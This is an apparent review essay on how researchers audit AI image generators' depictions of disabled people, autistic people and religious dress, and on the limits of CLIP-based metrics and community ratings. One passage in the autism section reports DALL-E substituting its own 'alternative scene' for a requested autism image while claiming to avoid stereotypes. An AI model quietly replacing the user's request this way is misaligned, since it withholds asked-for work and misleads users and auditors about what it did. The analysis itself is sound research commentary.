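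About 35% of the pictures of blind people fell into the cluster with blindfolds. Blind people don't wear blindfolds, so if the captions are right, these pictures misrepresent them. Some of the "blindfolds" may be dark glasses that the captioning model mislabelled, since Lichtenberg and colleagues also mention sunglasses. Someone would have to look at a sample of the pictures to find out.

About 78% of the pictures of deaf people fell into the six clusters where people with no named impairment were common. The measurements can't show whether the generators ignored the word "deaf" or followed it correctly, because a deaf person without a hearing aid looks like anyone else.

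The settings differed by gender. The wheelchair cluster with men was most common for public places and activities such as commuting, parks and sports, while the wheelchair cluster with women was most common for homes, cafés, reading and cleaning.

### Diversity and the match with the prompt

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains. The researchers compute the similarity between every pair of *n* images, arrange the results in an *n* × *n* table and divide each entry by *n*. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the variation is spread. The score is

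exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

For 20 identical images, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, so the score is 1. For 20 images with no similarity, each eigenvalue is 1/20 and the score is 20, but real photographs of people are never that different. If every pair among 20 images has a similarity of 0.88, the score is about 2.0, and at 0.80 it is about 2.8. A score of 2 therefore means that the pictures are all very similar, not that the generator draws two types of disabled people.

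INCLUDE-BENCH found lower diversity when the prompt mentioned a disability, especially for "mobility impaired" and "disabled". Part of this drop is expected, because any added description rules out some pictures. "Photo of a tall person" would probably also produce less varied images than "photo of a person". A comparison with adjectives like "tall" would show how much of the drop is specific to disability. Images can also be uniform without wheelchairs. The last cluster in the table, full of young men reading and studying, scored 2.05, hardly more than the wheelchair clusters.

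The two wheelchair clusters also had the highest CLIP match. Lichtenberg and colleagues conclude that generators trade diversity for recognisability by drawing the marker that most clearly separates disabled people from others. That is plausible, but CLIP, like the generators, was trained on captioned pictures. If most of the pictures captioned "disabled" showed wheelchairs, CLIP will rate a wheelchair as a better match than a hearing aid, whatever the generator does. A developer who selected images by their CLIP match would end up with even more wheelchairs.

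### Warmth and competence

INCLUDE-BENCH also tries to measure how capable or friendly disabled people look in the pictures. It uses the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge groups by warmth (how friendly and trustworthy they seem) and competence (how able and confident they seem). Studies generally find that people rate disabled people as warm but not very competent.

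To score warmth, the researchers average CLIP's vectors for phrases with words such as "friendly" and "trustworthy", do the same for words such as "cold" and "selfish", and subtract the second average from the first. After scaling the difference to length 1, they multiply it with the vector of each image:

warmth score = **image** · (**warm** − **cold**) / |**warm** − **cold**|

A higher score means the image lies further in the "warm" direction. The competence score works the same way, using words such as "smart" and "confident" at one end and "lazy" and "ignorant" at the other.

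Pictures of people described as mobility impaired, disabled or impaired scored lowest on both warmth and competence, and pictures made without naming an impairment scored highest on competence. Adding an activity to the prompt raised the competence scores of these three groups. The low warmth scores don't match what people say about disabled people in surveys. Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that the scores match measures of implicit attitudes, which find negative associations on both scales, and suggest that people may hide such attitudes when asked directly.

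The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The score measures CLIP's associations, so a wheelchair could lower it even if the person looks friendly. In support of this, "smiling" was among the most common caption words in the second wheelchair cluster, yet the prompts that supplied most of its pictures had the lowest warmth scores. The researchers could test this explanation by editing the wheelchair out of a picture and scoring it again, or by asking people to rate the same images. Until then, the scores are weak evidence about how the generators portray disabled people's character.

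### Who appears as disabled

The results were clearest for age. Qwen3-VL labelled each person's apparent age, gender and race. The researchers then divided each group's share when the prompt named an impairment by its share when the prompt named none. A ratio of 1 means that mentioning the impairment did not change the group's share.

| Group | Mobility impaired | Disabled | Blind | Deaf | Mute |
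|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older white women | 19.62 | 11.40 | 5.45 | 3.16 | 0.92 |
| Older white men | 9.37 | 7.50 | 7.19 | 2.91 | 1.83 |
| Older Asian men | 2.91 | 3.09 | 5.49 | 1.28 | 2.97 |
| Young white women | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Young Asian men | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Older white women appeared 19.62 times as often when the prompt mentioned a mobility impairment. They may still have been a minority of the people shown with one. If they were 1% of the people in the comparison pictures, they would be about 20% of those with a mobility impairment. They can't have been more than 5.1% of the comparison group, since 19.62 times any larger share would exceed 100%. Generators rarely draw older women by default, and dividing by a small share produces a large ratio.

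A ratio above 1 isn't necessarily a distortion, because older people are more likely to be disabled. But in a real population the ratio has an upper limit, because it equals the rate of impairment within the group divided by the rate in the whole population. Lichtenberg and colleagues quote a rate of 12.2% for mobility impairments among US adults, so even if every older white woman had one, the group's ratio would be only 1 / 0.122 = 8.2. For disability of any kind, which affects 28.7% of US adults, the limit is 3.5. INCLUDE-BENCH found a ratio of 11.4, which is above both limits.

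These limits are rough because the benchmark pools prompts that name an age or an activity, but the observed ratios are more than twice as high. Compared with the US population, the generators therefore seem to draw too few older white women by default, too many when the prompt mentions disability, or both. An auditor who saw only the pictures of disabled people couldn't tell which of these is true.

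Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the programs they used for cropping, captioning and scoring carry biases from their own training data. No disabled people rated the images, because there were too many images to rate, and the researchers say that automatic measures may miss subtler harms. But disabled people could feasibly have rated a small sample, and even a few hundred images would have shown whether the clusters and scores reflect something that viewers notice. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) did find that participants in focus groups with 25 disabled people objected to similar stock images of disability.

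### Conditions that neither audit covers

INCLUDE-BENCH and the first experiment by Tian and colleagues both leave out conditions without visible signs. Tian and colleagues excluded chronic illnesses and certain mental health conditions because still pictures tend to suggest them through mood or setting instead of a marker on the person. Their second experiment covers three mental disorders by measuring the emotional tone of the pictures. Lichtenberg and colleagues excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities because these are less visible.

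This makes sense for the methods they chose, because if "a person with depression" produced dim rooms, CLIP similarity would mostly measure the dimness. But the choice leaves out a large group. In the US figures that Lichtenberg and colleagues quote, cognitive impairments are the most common type of disability, at 13.8% of adults, slightly ahead of mobility impairments.

The omission also affects what the remaining results mean. The test by Tian and colleagues compares mobility impairment only with blindness and deafness. If a generator sometimes drew a disabled person with no visible marker, perhaps to represent someone with autism or epilepsy, the test would still count the picture as closer to one of the three, probably deafness, since generated deaf people often look like everyone else.

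Abdel Magid and colleagues could include bipolar disorder and chronic illness in their audit because they used an object detector. The detector can find hospital beds in images of people with a chronic illness, but it can't determine how a generator should depict an invisible illness that most patients live with at home.

### Disabled people under neutral prompts

Few studies have counted how often disabled people appear when the prompt doesn't mention disability. Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, examined 180 SDXL images, ten for each of 18 prompts. The prompts named roles such as an executive, a citizen or a feminist, or everyday activities such as eating. None mentioned disability, and the researchers saw no disabled people in the images.

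A count of zero in 180 images is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.7%, by the rule of three. The table shows the probability of a zero count at different true shares.

| True share with a visible disability | Chance of seeing none in 180 images |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 16% |

SDXL probably shows visible disability in fewer than 2% of pictures made with such prompts, though it might not leave disability out entirely. Jääskeläinen and colleagues may also have missed some markers of disability, because they set out to interpret the images rather than estimate a rate.

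INCLUDE-BENCH contains a much larger set of suitable pictures, almost 15,000 made from prompts that didn't name an impairment. The researchers used them for comparison and didn't report how many showed a disabled person. The published clusters imply only that at most about 10% of these pictures fell into the two wheelchair clusters, and the true figure is probably much lower.

Some audits have people review every image but don't ask them to record disability. For *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two anaesthetists examined 4,400 generated images of medical staff and recorded sex, age group, skin tone, ethnicity and professional role. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, raters assessed the sex, age, weight, race and ethnicity of patients in 9,060 images covering 29 diseases. Recording visible disability as well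 would have produced a useful count. If the anaesthetists had looked for it and found none, the true share of images showing a visible disability would almost certainly have been below 0.07%.

### The missing baseline

An auditor who had a count of the disabled people in a generator's images would still need a population figure to compare it with. Lichtenberg and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's estimate that about 16% of people worldwide have a disability. A different survey, with its own definition of disability, puts the figure for US adults at 28.7%. A generator that shows no disabled people would fall about 16 percentage points short of the first figure and about 29 short of the second.

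Both figures include people whose disability isn't visible, and no available statistic gives the share who would look disabled in a photograph. It would be hard to get a single figure from a survey because the answer depends on the picture. A full-length photograph of someone in shorts would show an artificial leg that a portrait would leave out, and someone who uses a cane outdoors may not use one at a desk.

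Without that statistic, the auditor can give only a range for the gap. If the visible share is between 0 and 16%, a generator that never shows a disabled person has a gap between 0 and −16 points. The gap can't be exactly zero, because disabled people do appear in real photographs.

Auditors could narrow the range by checking for a single marker, such as a wheelchair or a hearing aid. National surveys that ask who uses that device could supply a baseline for it, though not for disability in general. Auditors could also narrow the range by labeling real photographs in the same way as the generated ones. For pictures of gardeners, for example, coders could count visible markers in 1,000 photographs of real gardeners with similar framing. The photographs would have to come from ordinary workplaces rather than the media, which also leave disabled people out. In a 2024 survey quoted by Lichtenberg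 and colleagues, only 2% of disabled respondents felt represented in the media.

A baseline is also needed to judge whether image generators show disabled people in wheelchairs too often, and existing statistics provide only an upper limit. According to these statistics, 12.2% of US adults have a mobility impairment and 28.7% have any disability, so at most 43% of disabled adults have a mobility impairment. The share who use a wheelchair must be smaller, since many people with mobility impairments walk. Wheelchairs in 73% or nearly 100% of pictures of disabled people are therefore far too many.

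These generators could draw white canes, hearing aids, crutches and artificial limbs much more often than they do, even if every picture of "a disabled person" had to show the disability. A developer could argue that it does have to, because otherwise the user will think the generator ignored the prompt. The right comparison would then be the share of wheelchair users among people with visible disabilities, which is higher than their share among all disabled people. The surveys don't report that figure either.

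## Disability judged by people, including conditions that do not show

People can judge whether the generator drew wheelchairs correctly and whether a wheelchair user would find the pictures demeaning, which an auditor can't learn by counting wheelchairs. They may also notice what the pictures leave out.

*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated picture of a woman of short stature at a blackboard with a stepping stool. A representative of a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature rated it "bad". She approved of the blackboard but thought the woman looked like a child in uniform and that anyone could easily fall off the stool. The stools her community uses fold up and have a second step. An object detector would have correctly labelled the person and the stool but missed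 these problems.

Automatic metrics can give a worse picture a higher score. Thieme and colleagues cite earlier work in which common quality metrics, including one based on CLIP, often gave low scores to authentic pictures of assistive devices, and gave high scores to incorrect ones, such as Braille displays drawn as paper.

### What the focus groups objected to

In the 2024 study *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, 25 disabled people in eight focus groups discussed pictures from three widely used image generators. They found that the generators repeatedly produced the same reductive archetypes for each disability, many of which matched common stereotypes. Kelly Avery Mack led the study, and the team included four Google research scientists, according to CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington.

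The study lists 17 types of stereotype. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later picked out those that can appear in a single picture and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Stereotypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pity | Sad, lonely or idle people | A person who looks in pain, though the prompt only mentioned disability |
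| Extremes | Superheroes, bionic devices, horror imagery | A person with glowing body parts |
| Illness and death | Medical settings, afterlife imagery | Clouds and a rainbow around the person |
| Assistive devices | Devices that are wrong, misused, outdated or more prominent than the person | A white cane held in the armpit |

Errors in devices are the easiest of these to establish, but only if the viewer knows the device. One picture showed a hearing aid that looked nothing like a real one, and generators sometimes give wheelchairs too many wheels. In a later experiment by Mack and colleagues, a participant without a disability couldn't tell whether the equipment on a deaf person's head was realistic.

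Focus group participants also objected to the attitudes some pictures conveyed, calling it "dehumanizing" when a picture emphasized the device over its user. They generally wanted to see disabled people leading ordinary lives, but they didn't agree on everything. For example, sadness is a symptom of depression, so a sad face could be a fair depiction of someone with the condition or a caricature that reduces the person to the illness. If an auditor averaged the ratings of people who disagree about this, the result would be a middling score that none of them had given.

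Some of the 17 stereotypes only show across a set of pictures. For example, a hundred pictures of wheelchair users in a row give a distorted view of disability, even if each picture is unobjectionable by itself. The participants therefore suggested that generators return several different pictures for each prompt. They also suggested displaying the prompt with the picture.

Abdel Magid and colleagues designed their disability experiment to replicate and extend the focus groups' findings by machine. Their object detector could measure how often wheelchairs appeared, but not whether an image focused on the wheelchair instead of the person sitting in it.

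### Prompts written by disabled people

Researchers usually choose the prompts in such studies, so participants react to pictures they might never have requested. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) instead had 21 people with various disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs write and edit their own prompts, choosing both the topics and the terms.

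Their prompts revealed harms involving disability combined with race and class, which earlier work had not discussed. Standard prompts such as "a disabled person" can easily miss these harms because they don't specify race or class. Lichtenberg and colleagues added race to some prompts in INCLUDE-BENCH, but not class.

Bennett and colleagues also sorted the participants' vocabulary into categories that later audits can use. Word choice can change an audit's results, as it did for "disabled" and "impaired" in INCLUDE-BENCH. If the prompts use terms that disabled people rarely type, the audit may measure default images that differ from the ones they usually see.

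Editing the prompts mostly failed to improve the pictures, which weakens the common defence of biased defaults that dissatisfied users can add detail. Mack and colleagues observed the same problem when they interviewed ten people who were using DALL-E 3. One of them had learned from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked for a picture of this and got five that didn't show it, even after she described the technique in the prompt. She began to wonder whether the technique existed.

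Another interviewee asked for "a person with one arm" and got people with slings and casts. Changing the prompt to "a person with a prosthetic arm" was meant to solve this, but the new prompt describes a different group, because not everyone with one arm wears a prosthesis.

These studies support one another less than their number suggests because their research teams overlap. Bennett and Kane were also on the team that ran the 2024 focus groups, and Mack led both that study and the 2026 one. The researchers may share assumptions about what counts as a good picture.

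### Three organisations define a good picture

Thieme and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, asked disabled people what they wanted to see instead of what offended them. They worked with two organisations in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and with an organisation in the United States for people with dwarfism.

They chose these disabilities because of an internal review at Microsoft. Two disability experts examined pictures that an off-the-shelf service had generated from 662 prompts (612 harmless and 50 adversarial) covering ten main types of disability. The experts found higher defect rates for people with dwarfism and for people who are blind or have low vision, but the footnote describing the review gives no rates and doesn't name the service. Microsoft therefore has figures of the kind missing from its model card for MAI-Image-2.6.

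Each organisation appointed a project lead, who worked with the researchers in three phases:

1. The lead picked 10 to 12 pictures that represented the community well, explained each choice, developed the main themes and discussed them with members.
2. The lead assembled a library meant to hold 400 images. The suggested plan was five themes with four sub-themes each and about 20 images per sub-theme, or 5 × 4 × 20 = 400.
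3. The lead rated generated pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Five prompts from each of about 20 sub-themes, run through three generators, gave about 5 × 20 × 3 = 300 pictures per community.

The generators were OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Google's Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. A language model wrote the prompts from each library image and the lead's explanation of why the image was good, so the prompts covered situations that mattered to the community, such as a blind teacher with a student.

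The library's even structure didn't match real life. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments found only seven images for the digital economy and 13 for farming. There are about 400 types of dwarfism, so one picture of each would have filled the American library and left no room for variety in age, race or family.

Ratings were better for pictures with natural body proportions, believable settings and people interacting with others, and worse when the disability was unrecognisable or a device was wrong. Each rating combined all these considerations into one number, so a 2 could mean a dangerous stool or an adult who looks like a child. A developer would need the leads' optional comments to know what to fix.

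The rating task limits what an auditor could conclude from the scores in two ways. The researchers removed clearly offensive pictures beforehand to spare the leads, so the ratings make the generators look better than they are. An auditor could avoid this by counting the removed pictures separately. Each community's ratings also came only from its lead, so they reflect one well-informed person's opinion, and inter-rater agreement can't be measured.

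### Disagreements and who gets to speak

The leads did consult members during the first phase, but the consultations reached some people and missed others.

| Organisation | Members or reach | People consulted | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | Over 3,000 | 16 | Rural members, younger children, students |
| Short stature, Kenya | Over 600 | 57 | Elderly members |
| Dwarfism, US | Over 7,500 | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members, the inclusion director, the young adults' coordinator |

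The 16 people with vision impairments all lived in or around Nairobi and had formal jobs. Some feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, though the group recognised that leaving out such pictures would marginalise rural members. The lead decided to consult people in the countryside. He had assumed that people with vision impairments didn't farm, but he met many who did and added farming to the library.

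If an auditor using the library as a standard had relied only on the workshop, he might have marked down a generator for drawing a blind farmer. Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* describes the result of this kind of work as images of businesspeople, farmers and athletes instead of beggars on street corners.

The American lead faced a different dilemma over "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. A researcher asked whether generated pictures should show a future without it. The lead was open to the idea, but said she would feel validated if some pictures still showed the staring, because it is part of her community's experience. A coder from outside that community would probably have marked all such pictures as demeaning.

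Even the two organisations for people with dwarfism had different preferences. The Kenyan lead preferred the term "people of short stature" and emphasised education, while the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism" and emphasised family and celebration. An auditor who applied one standard to pictures of dwarfism would have to overrule one of them.

Thieme and colleagues argue that advocacy organisations are reasonable representatives because they have a defined membership and established ways to settle disagreements. Relying on them seems better than hiring anonymous raters. In earlier research they cite, raters from outside the region shown in a picture tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotypical images and overlook realistic ones.

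But organisations have their own interests. An advocacy group wants the public to think well of its members, so it may favour pictures of success over pictures of hardship. Companies have a more obvious conflict. Microsoft's article also features Ottobock, a prosthetics manufacturer that wants better representation of people with limb differences in AI training data. Ottobock has a commercial reason to prefer pictures of people who wear prostheses, so people with limb differences who don't wear them should have a say too.

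### Teaching users to spot stereotypes

Many people who need a picture of a disabled person aren't disabled themselves and can't consult an organisation every time. Mack and colleagues tested whether a short lesson or automatic feedback would help them choose one. They asked 103 US adults, recruited online, to imagine preparing a presentation about people with disabilities.

Each participant saw ten DALL-E 3 pictures, two from each of the four groups of stereotypes and two without stereotypes. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated how likely they were to use each picture and how well it represented the person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive a one-page lesson on the four groups, feedback from the language model GPT-4o mini on each picture, both or neither. Afterward, everyone rated the same ten pictures again.

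The table shows how much each measure changed the log-odds of a higher rating for pictures with stereotypes, compared with the change among participants who got neither measure. A negative number means lower ratings.

| Rating | Lesson | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of use | −0.62 (*p* = 0.01) | −0.16 (*p* = 0.52) |
| Quality of representation | −0.48 (*p* = 0.06) | −0.03 (*p* = 0.90) |

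The lesson made participants less likely to use the stereotyped pictures. It cut the odds of a higher rating by 46% (e^(−0.62) = 0.54), and the average rating fell by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Ratings of pictures without stereotypes didn't change, so the lesson didn't just make people more negative in general. But it didn't significantly change their view of how well the pictures represented disability. The page also contained instructions such as "Don't use images that look extraordinary or extreme", so some participants may have followed them without changing their minds.

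AI feedback had no significant effect on either rating, but the experiment was too small to show that it is useless. The standard error for likelihood of use was 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.65 to +0.33, which includes an effect as large as the lesson's.

Poor feedback may explain the weak result. The researchers found stereotypes in 40 of the 50 pictures, and GPT-4o mini detected none in 17 of those 40, a miss rate of 43%. Mack and colleagues report the rate as 34% because they divide by all 50 pictures. When the feedback was wrong, participants changed their ratings to match it more than half the time.

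The researchers' own labels are also open to dispute. The coders reached a kappa of 0.74 to 0.79 for three of the four groups of stereotypes, but 0.37 for illness and death. They rarely used that label, and they agreed on 90% of the pictures. One picture that they linked to death or the afterlife showed a man with ALS, a progressive nerve disease, wearing a suit in a park. Participants gave it the highest average rating in its group, and several praised how normal it looked, though one wondered whether the man was thinking of going to heaven.

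### Wanting the person to look disabled

Participants overwhelmingly wanted the person in the picture to "look" disabled. One wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". Several said a stereotype was acceptable if it made the disability visible, and some believed disabled people should be shown suffering or in need of help. One preferred that a picture of epilepsy show a seizure.

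By contrast, disabled people in the earlier focus groups wanted to see unremarkable people doing everyday things. About a third of the participants in the experiment were disabled, and they tended to give stereotyped pictures lower ratings than the other participants did, though the researchers didn't test that difference statistically. Most of the disabled participants reported neurodivergence, a mental health condition or another health condition, while four had a mobility disability and one was blind or visually impaired. The study only admitted people who could comfortably view the pictures, which kept many blind people from judging how DALL-E 3 depicted them.

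Demanding a visible sign of disability causes the most trouble with conditions that have none. DALL-E 3 showed a person with bipolar disorder in two-tone swimming trunks and a person with epilepsy holding a book about epilepsy. The lowest-rated picture without stereotypes showed a person with bipolar disorder in a grocery shop, and the main complaint was that the person didn't look disabled enough. Other participants approved of such pictures because they showed a person with the condition doing something ordinary.

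One viewer may see a stereotype in an image that another finds accurate. An interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rejected a peaceful image and kept changing the prompt until the person in it looked angry and stressed, as she often felt. The AI feedback then flagged the picture for inviting pity, and she disagreed.

### Autism in successive versions

Newer generators draw hands and faces better, but they may not handle invisible conditions better. Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, examined this for autism, a form of neurodiversity (natural differences in how people think and perceive). The team, which included two autistic researchers, ran the same 53 prompts through five generators and then, in most cases about a year later, through newer versions or a successor.

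Two coders scored each picture from 0 to 10, with one point for each of these features: child, white, male, puzzle pieces, the colour blue, a modified brain or head, isolation, medical themes, negative or blank emotion, and a nerdy character. The puzzle piece is a common symbol of autism that many autistic people reject because it suggests something is missing.

| Generator | First average | Second average | Significant change |
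|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, 2024 and 2025 | 2.91 | 3.53 | Yes (*p* < 0.05) |
| Midjourney 5.1 and 7 | 3.72 | 4.15 | No |
| Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 Pro | 2.90 | 2.93 | No |
| Stable Diffusion 1.6 and 3.5 | 3.92 | 2.74 | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Janus-Pro, two versions | 3.36 | 3.28 | No |

Wodziński and colleagues' tests show that Stable Diffusion improved between versions and DALL-E got worse, although they conclude that stereotyping didn't change. The average of the five scores did stay almost the same, at 3.36 and 3.33. The evidence for DALL-E is weak, because a *p*-value just under 0.05 isn't unusual among five tests. The improvement in Stable Diffusion is much harder to attribute to chance. The article also gives FLUX's average as 4.15 in one place and 2.93 in another, which makes the averages less certain.

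An average score of about 3.3 doesn't mean that a typical picture is demeaning, because any picture of a white boy gets three points, even if he is happily playing with friends. Being white, male or young is a stereotype only when most of the pictures in a set look that way. Puzzle pieces and broken heads are objectionable even in a single picture, so the score would be easier to interpret if it counted them separately.

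The researchers also made 265 comparison pictures with prompts that left out "autistic" or replaced "autism" with "neurotypicality". These pictures scored significantly lower for every generator, and only four contained puzzle pieces. The difference shows that mentioning autism changes what the generators draw.

However, some of the prompts, such as "Visualize autism", named a concept without mentioning a person, which made symbolic images more likely. In DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, the comparison prompts, including some for "neurotypicality", produced brains and modified heads more often than the autism prompts did. An audit of how generators depict autistic people should therefore report results for prompts about people separately from results for prompts about the concept.

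Given the prompt "Visualize autism without using a puzzle theme", every generator except Janus-Pro still included puzzle imagery. In other cases, DALL-E returned a message that the topic was complex and that it would create an alternative scene to avoid stereotypes, but some of these scenes still contained stereotypes. Such a substitution is harder to detect than a refusal because an automatic audit will score the picture as if it had followed the prompt.

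### What a fair picture of an invisible condition could be

Wodziński and colleagues doubt that a picture can be both recognisable as autism and free of stereotypes. Autism often has no visible features, so a generator can make it recognisable only by using symbols and habits that viewers already associate with it.

A fair picture of an autistic person could therefore look like a picture of anyone else. An auditor could test for this by showing viewers pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, with and without the word "autistic", and asking them to pick out the autistic person. If they chose correctly about half the time, the generator would have added no visible stereotype. A generator that ignored the word would also pass, but that may be the right result for a single portrait.

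Across many pictures, the people shown should still vary as autistic people do, and checking this requires a baseline. Wodziński and colleagues counted 281 males and 86 females in the generated images, so 77% were male. That is close to the share among diagnosed people, since doctors diagnose autism three to four times as often in males. But the researchers attribute this ratio to bias in diagnosis. If they are right, a generator that matches the clinical figures reproduces that bias, which leads doctors to overlook autistic women and girls.

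Someone making a leaflet about autism may still need readers to know what the picture is about, and can add a caption instead of giving the person in it a puzzle piece or an unhappy face. Showing the prompt with the picture, as the 2024 focus groups suggested, would have a similar effect. Some participants in the experiment by Mack and colleagues also proposed captions, which seem the best solution for portraits of people with invisible conditions.

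Hiding the condition in every picture would not suit everyone. Research on avatars that Thieme and colleagues review found that some disabled people see disability as a core part of their identity and want to show it, while others prefer not to, at least in some settings. The woman with PTSD wanted her anger to show. A generator could serve both groups by leaving out signs of a condition unless the prompt asks for them.

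### Small samples, cost and repetition

A study with 25 participants can find problems but is too small to measure precisely what share of people object to them. If 10% of disabled people would notice a certain fault, the probability that at least one of 25 randomly chosen participants would notice it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. But if 12 of the 25 objected, the margin of error around that 48% would be about 20 percentage points. If only three participants had a specific disability, the chance that at least one of them would notice the fault would fall to 27%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume random selection and real participants are volunteers.

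Asking more people costs money, though the amount depends on the task. The three leads in the study by Thieme and colleagues each worked three days a week for three months, or about 117 days in total. Their work gave Microsoft three image libraries and roughly 900 ratings. Mack and colleagues paid each of their 103 participants $10 to rate ten pictures twice, or about $1 per picture.

At about $1 per rating, rating each of the 119,680 pictures in INCLUDE-BENCH once would cost about $120,000. Three ratings for each of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures would cost about $3,000, which many research groups can afford. Raters with a particular disability are harder to find and may charge more. An auditor could use their ratings to check both the rubrics that a model applies and INCLUDE-BENCH's automatic scores.

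Repeating a study of this kind is difficult because both the generator and the people judging its pictures may have changed. An auditor can tell these changes apart if the original researchers published their prompts, pictures and coding instructions, as Wodziński and colleagues did. New coders can first label the old pictures, which shows whether they apply the same standard as the original coders, and then label pictures that a current generator makes from the old prompts.

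The first step matters because coders' agreement depends heavily on their instructions. In the autism study, the coders' kappa was only 0.32 in the first practice round. It rose to 0.93 in the third, mainly because they had rewritten the definitions, then fell to 0.74 for the full first set of pictures. If a new team received only the names of the ten features, its kappa could start near 0.32 again, and a change in its results might come from the coders instead of the generator.

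## Religion and religious dress

Faith, like autism, isn't visible in a person's body, but believers often wear signs of it. An auditor can count the headscarves, turbans, skullcaps and crosses in a set of generated pictures, and also the churches, mosques and temples.

### What a headscarf count can show

An auditor who infers religion from a marker such as a headscarf makes the same two errors as a religion classifier, missing believers who don't wear the marker and counting people whose clothes reflect their region, their job or the weather. Headscarves also aren't specific to one faith. *2025 Passport Guidance September 2025* (2025), a template letter from the Council on American-Islamic Relations, describes the hijab as a scarf that traditionally covers a Muslim woman's hair, neck and ears. It compares the duty to wear one with the beliefs of Catholic nuns and Orthodox Jewish women,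 who also cover their heads.

The two errors combine like a classifier's missed cases and false alarms:

share with marker = believers × share of believers who wear it + others × share of others who wear something similar

Suppose that 30% of the women in one town are Muslim and 40% of them wear a headscarf, while 5% of the other women cover their hair for some other reason. The share of women with covered hair is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.155. In a second town, only 14% of the women are Muslim, but 80% of them wear a headscarf, so the share is 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.86 × 0.05, which is also 0.155. An auditor who found covered hair in 15.5% of generated women couldn't tell which town the pictures resembled, although the first has about twice the share of Muslims. This is another reason to label the object rather than the religion, which also avoids the EU's ban on inferring religion.

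Counting objects is still useful because viewers notice them. For *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), annotators in four regions looked at 12 sets of three pictures, where each set showed one person in a hijab and two in Western clothes. They consistently picked the person in the hijab as the most different, which is unsurprising because the hijab was the obvious difference. Two further sets compared the hijab with skin tone. Two women had the same skin tone but only one wore a hijab, and a third had a different skin tone and no hijab. The annotators again treated the hijab as the bigger difference. With only two sets, this evidence is very limited, but it suggests that an audit of skin tone alone can miss what viewers see first.

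### Markers that the prompt didn't ask for

Generators often add beards, robes or turbans when a prompt names only an ethnic group or a country. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki report in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* that Stable Diffusion XL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional attire. They noticed this while looking through a random sample of images, then used a measure of image similarity to test how much people of the same race resembled each other. The measure doesn't count beards or robes, so "nearly all" comes from the visual inspection. A beard is also an ambiguous marker, because it may be Muslim, Sikh, Orthodox Jewish or simply fashionable.

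Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, measured how often image generators show people in traditional clothing. The study used DALL-E 3 and Nano Banana Pro to draw people from 206 countries doing five everyday things, with one picture per model for each combination of country and activity, or 2,060 in total. Alsudais labelled a picture "traditional" if the clothing looked traditional for the country or its wider region. The share of pictures with this label was 28.4% overall, 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa, and 65.0% for South Asia.

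These figures don't give the share of people in religious dress, because the label "traditional" covers both a Saudi man's white robe, which is national dress, and a Saudi woman's headscarf, which may be both national and religious. The study also has only ten pictures per country, so the margin of error for a single country can reach 31 percentage points, and the regional figures are much more reliable.

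The 70.4% figure does not by itself show a distortion, because many people in the Gulf states wear traditional clothes every day. For jogging and football, Alsudais also recorded whether the clothes were impractical, and found that they were in 15.9% of the pictures. An auditor can identify this problem without population statistics, because a long robe is an odd default for a man playing football. The newer generator showed impractical clothes more often than DALL-E 3, at 18.2% compared with 13.6%.

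Prompt rewriting may be part of the cause. OpenAI's programming interface returns the expanded prompt that DALL-E 3 received, so Alsudais could compare it with the original. In one case, "a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal in their home" became a Middle Eastern couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The table compares how often the word "traditional" was added to the prompt with how often traditional clothing appeared.

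| Activity | Traditional clothing, both generators | "Traditional" in DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 44.7% | 88.5% |
| Drinking coffee in a café | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Playing football | 23.3% | 4.3% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Working from home on a laptop | 12.1% | 1.0% |

Among DALL-E 3's pictures with traditional clothing, 50.3% came from a rewritten prompt that contained the word "traditional", compared with 16.6% of the other pictures. This difference may overstate the word's effect on clothing, because the word and the clothing were both most common in cooking scenes. If the word had no effect within any activity, the rates in the table would still produce a gap of roughly 39% to 22%, so the mix of activities could account for about half the difference. The word may also describe the food, as it did in the Saudi example, where the couple were preparing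 "a traditional Saudi dish". Café scenes had nearly as much traditional clothing as cooking scenes, though far fewer of their prompts contained the word.

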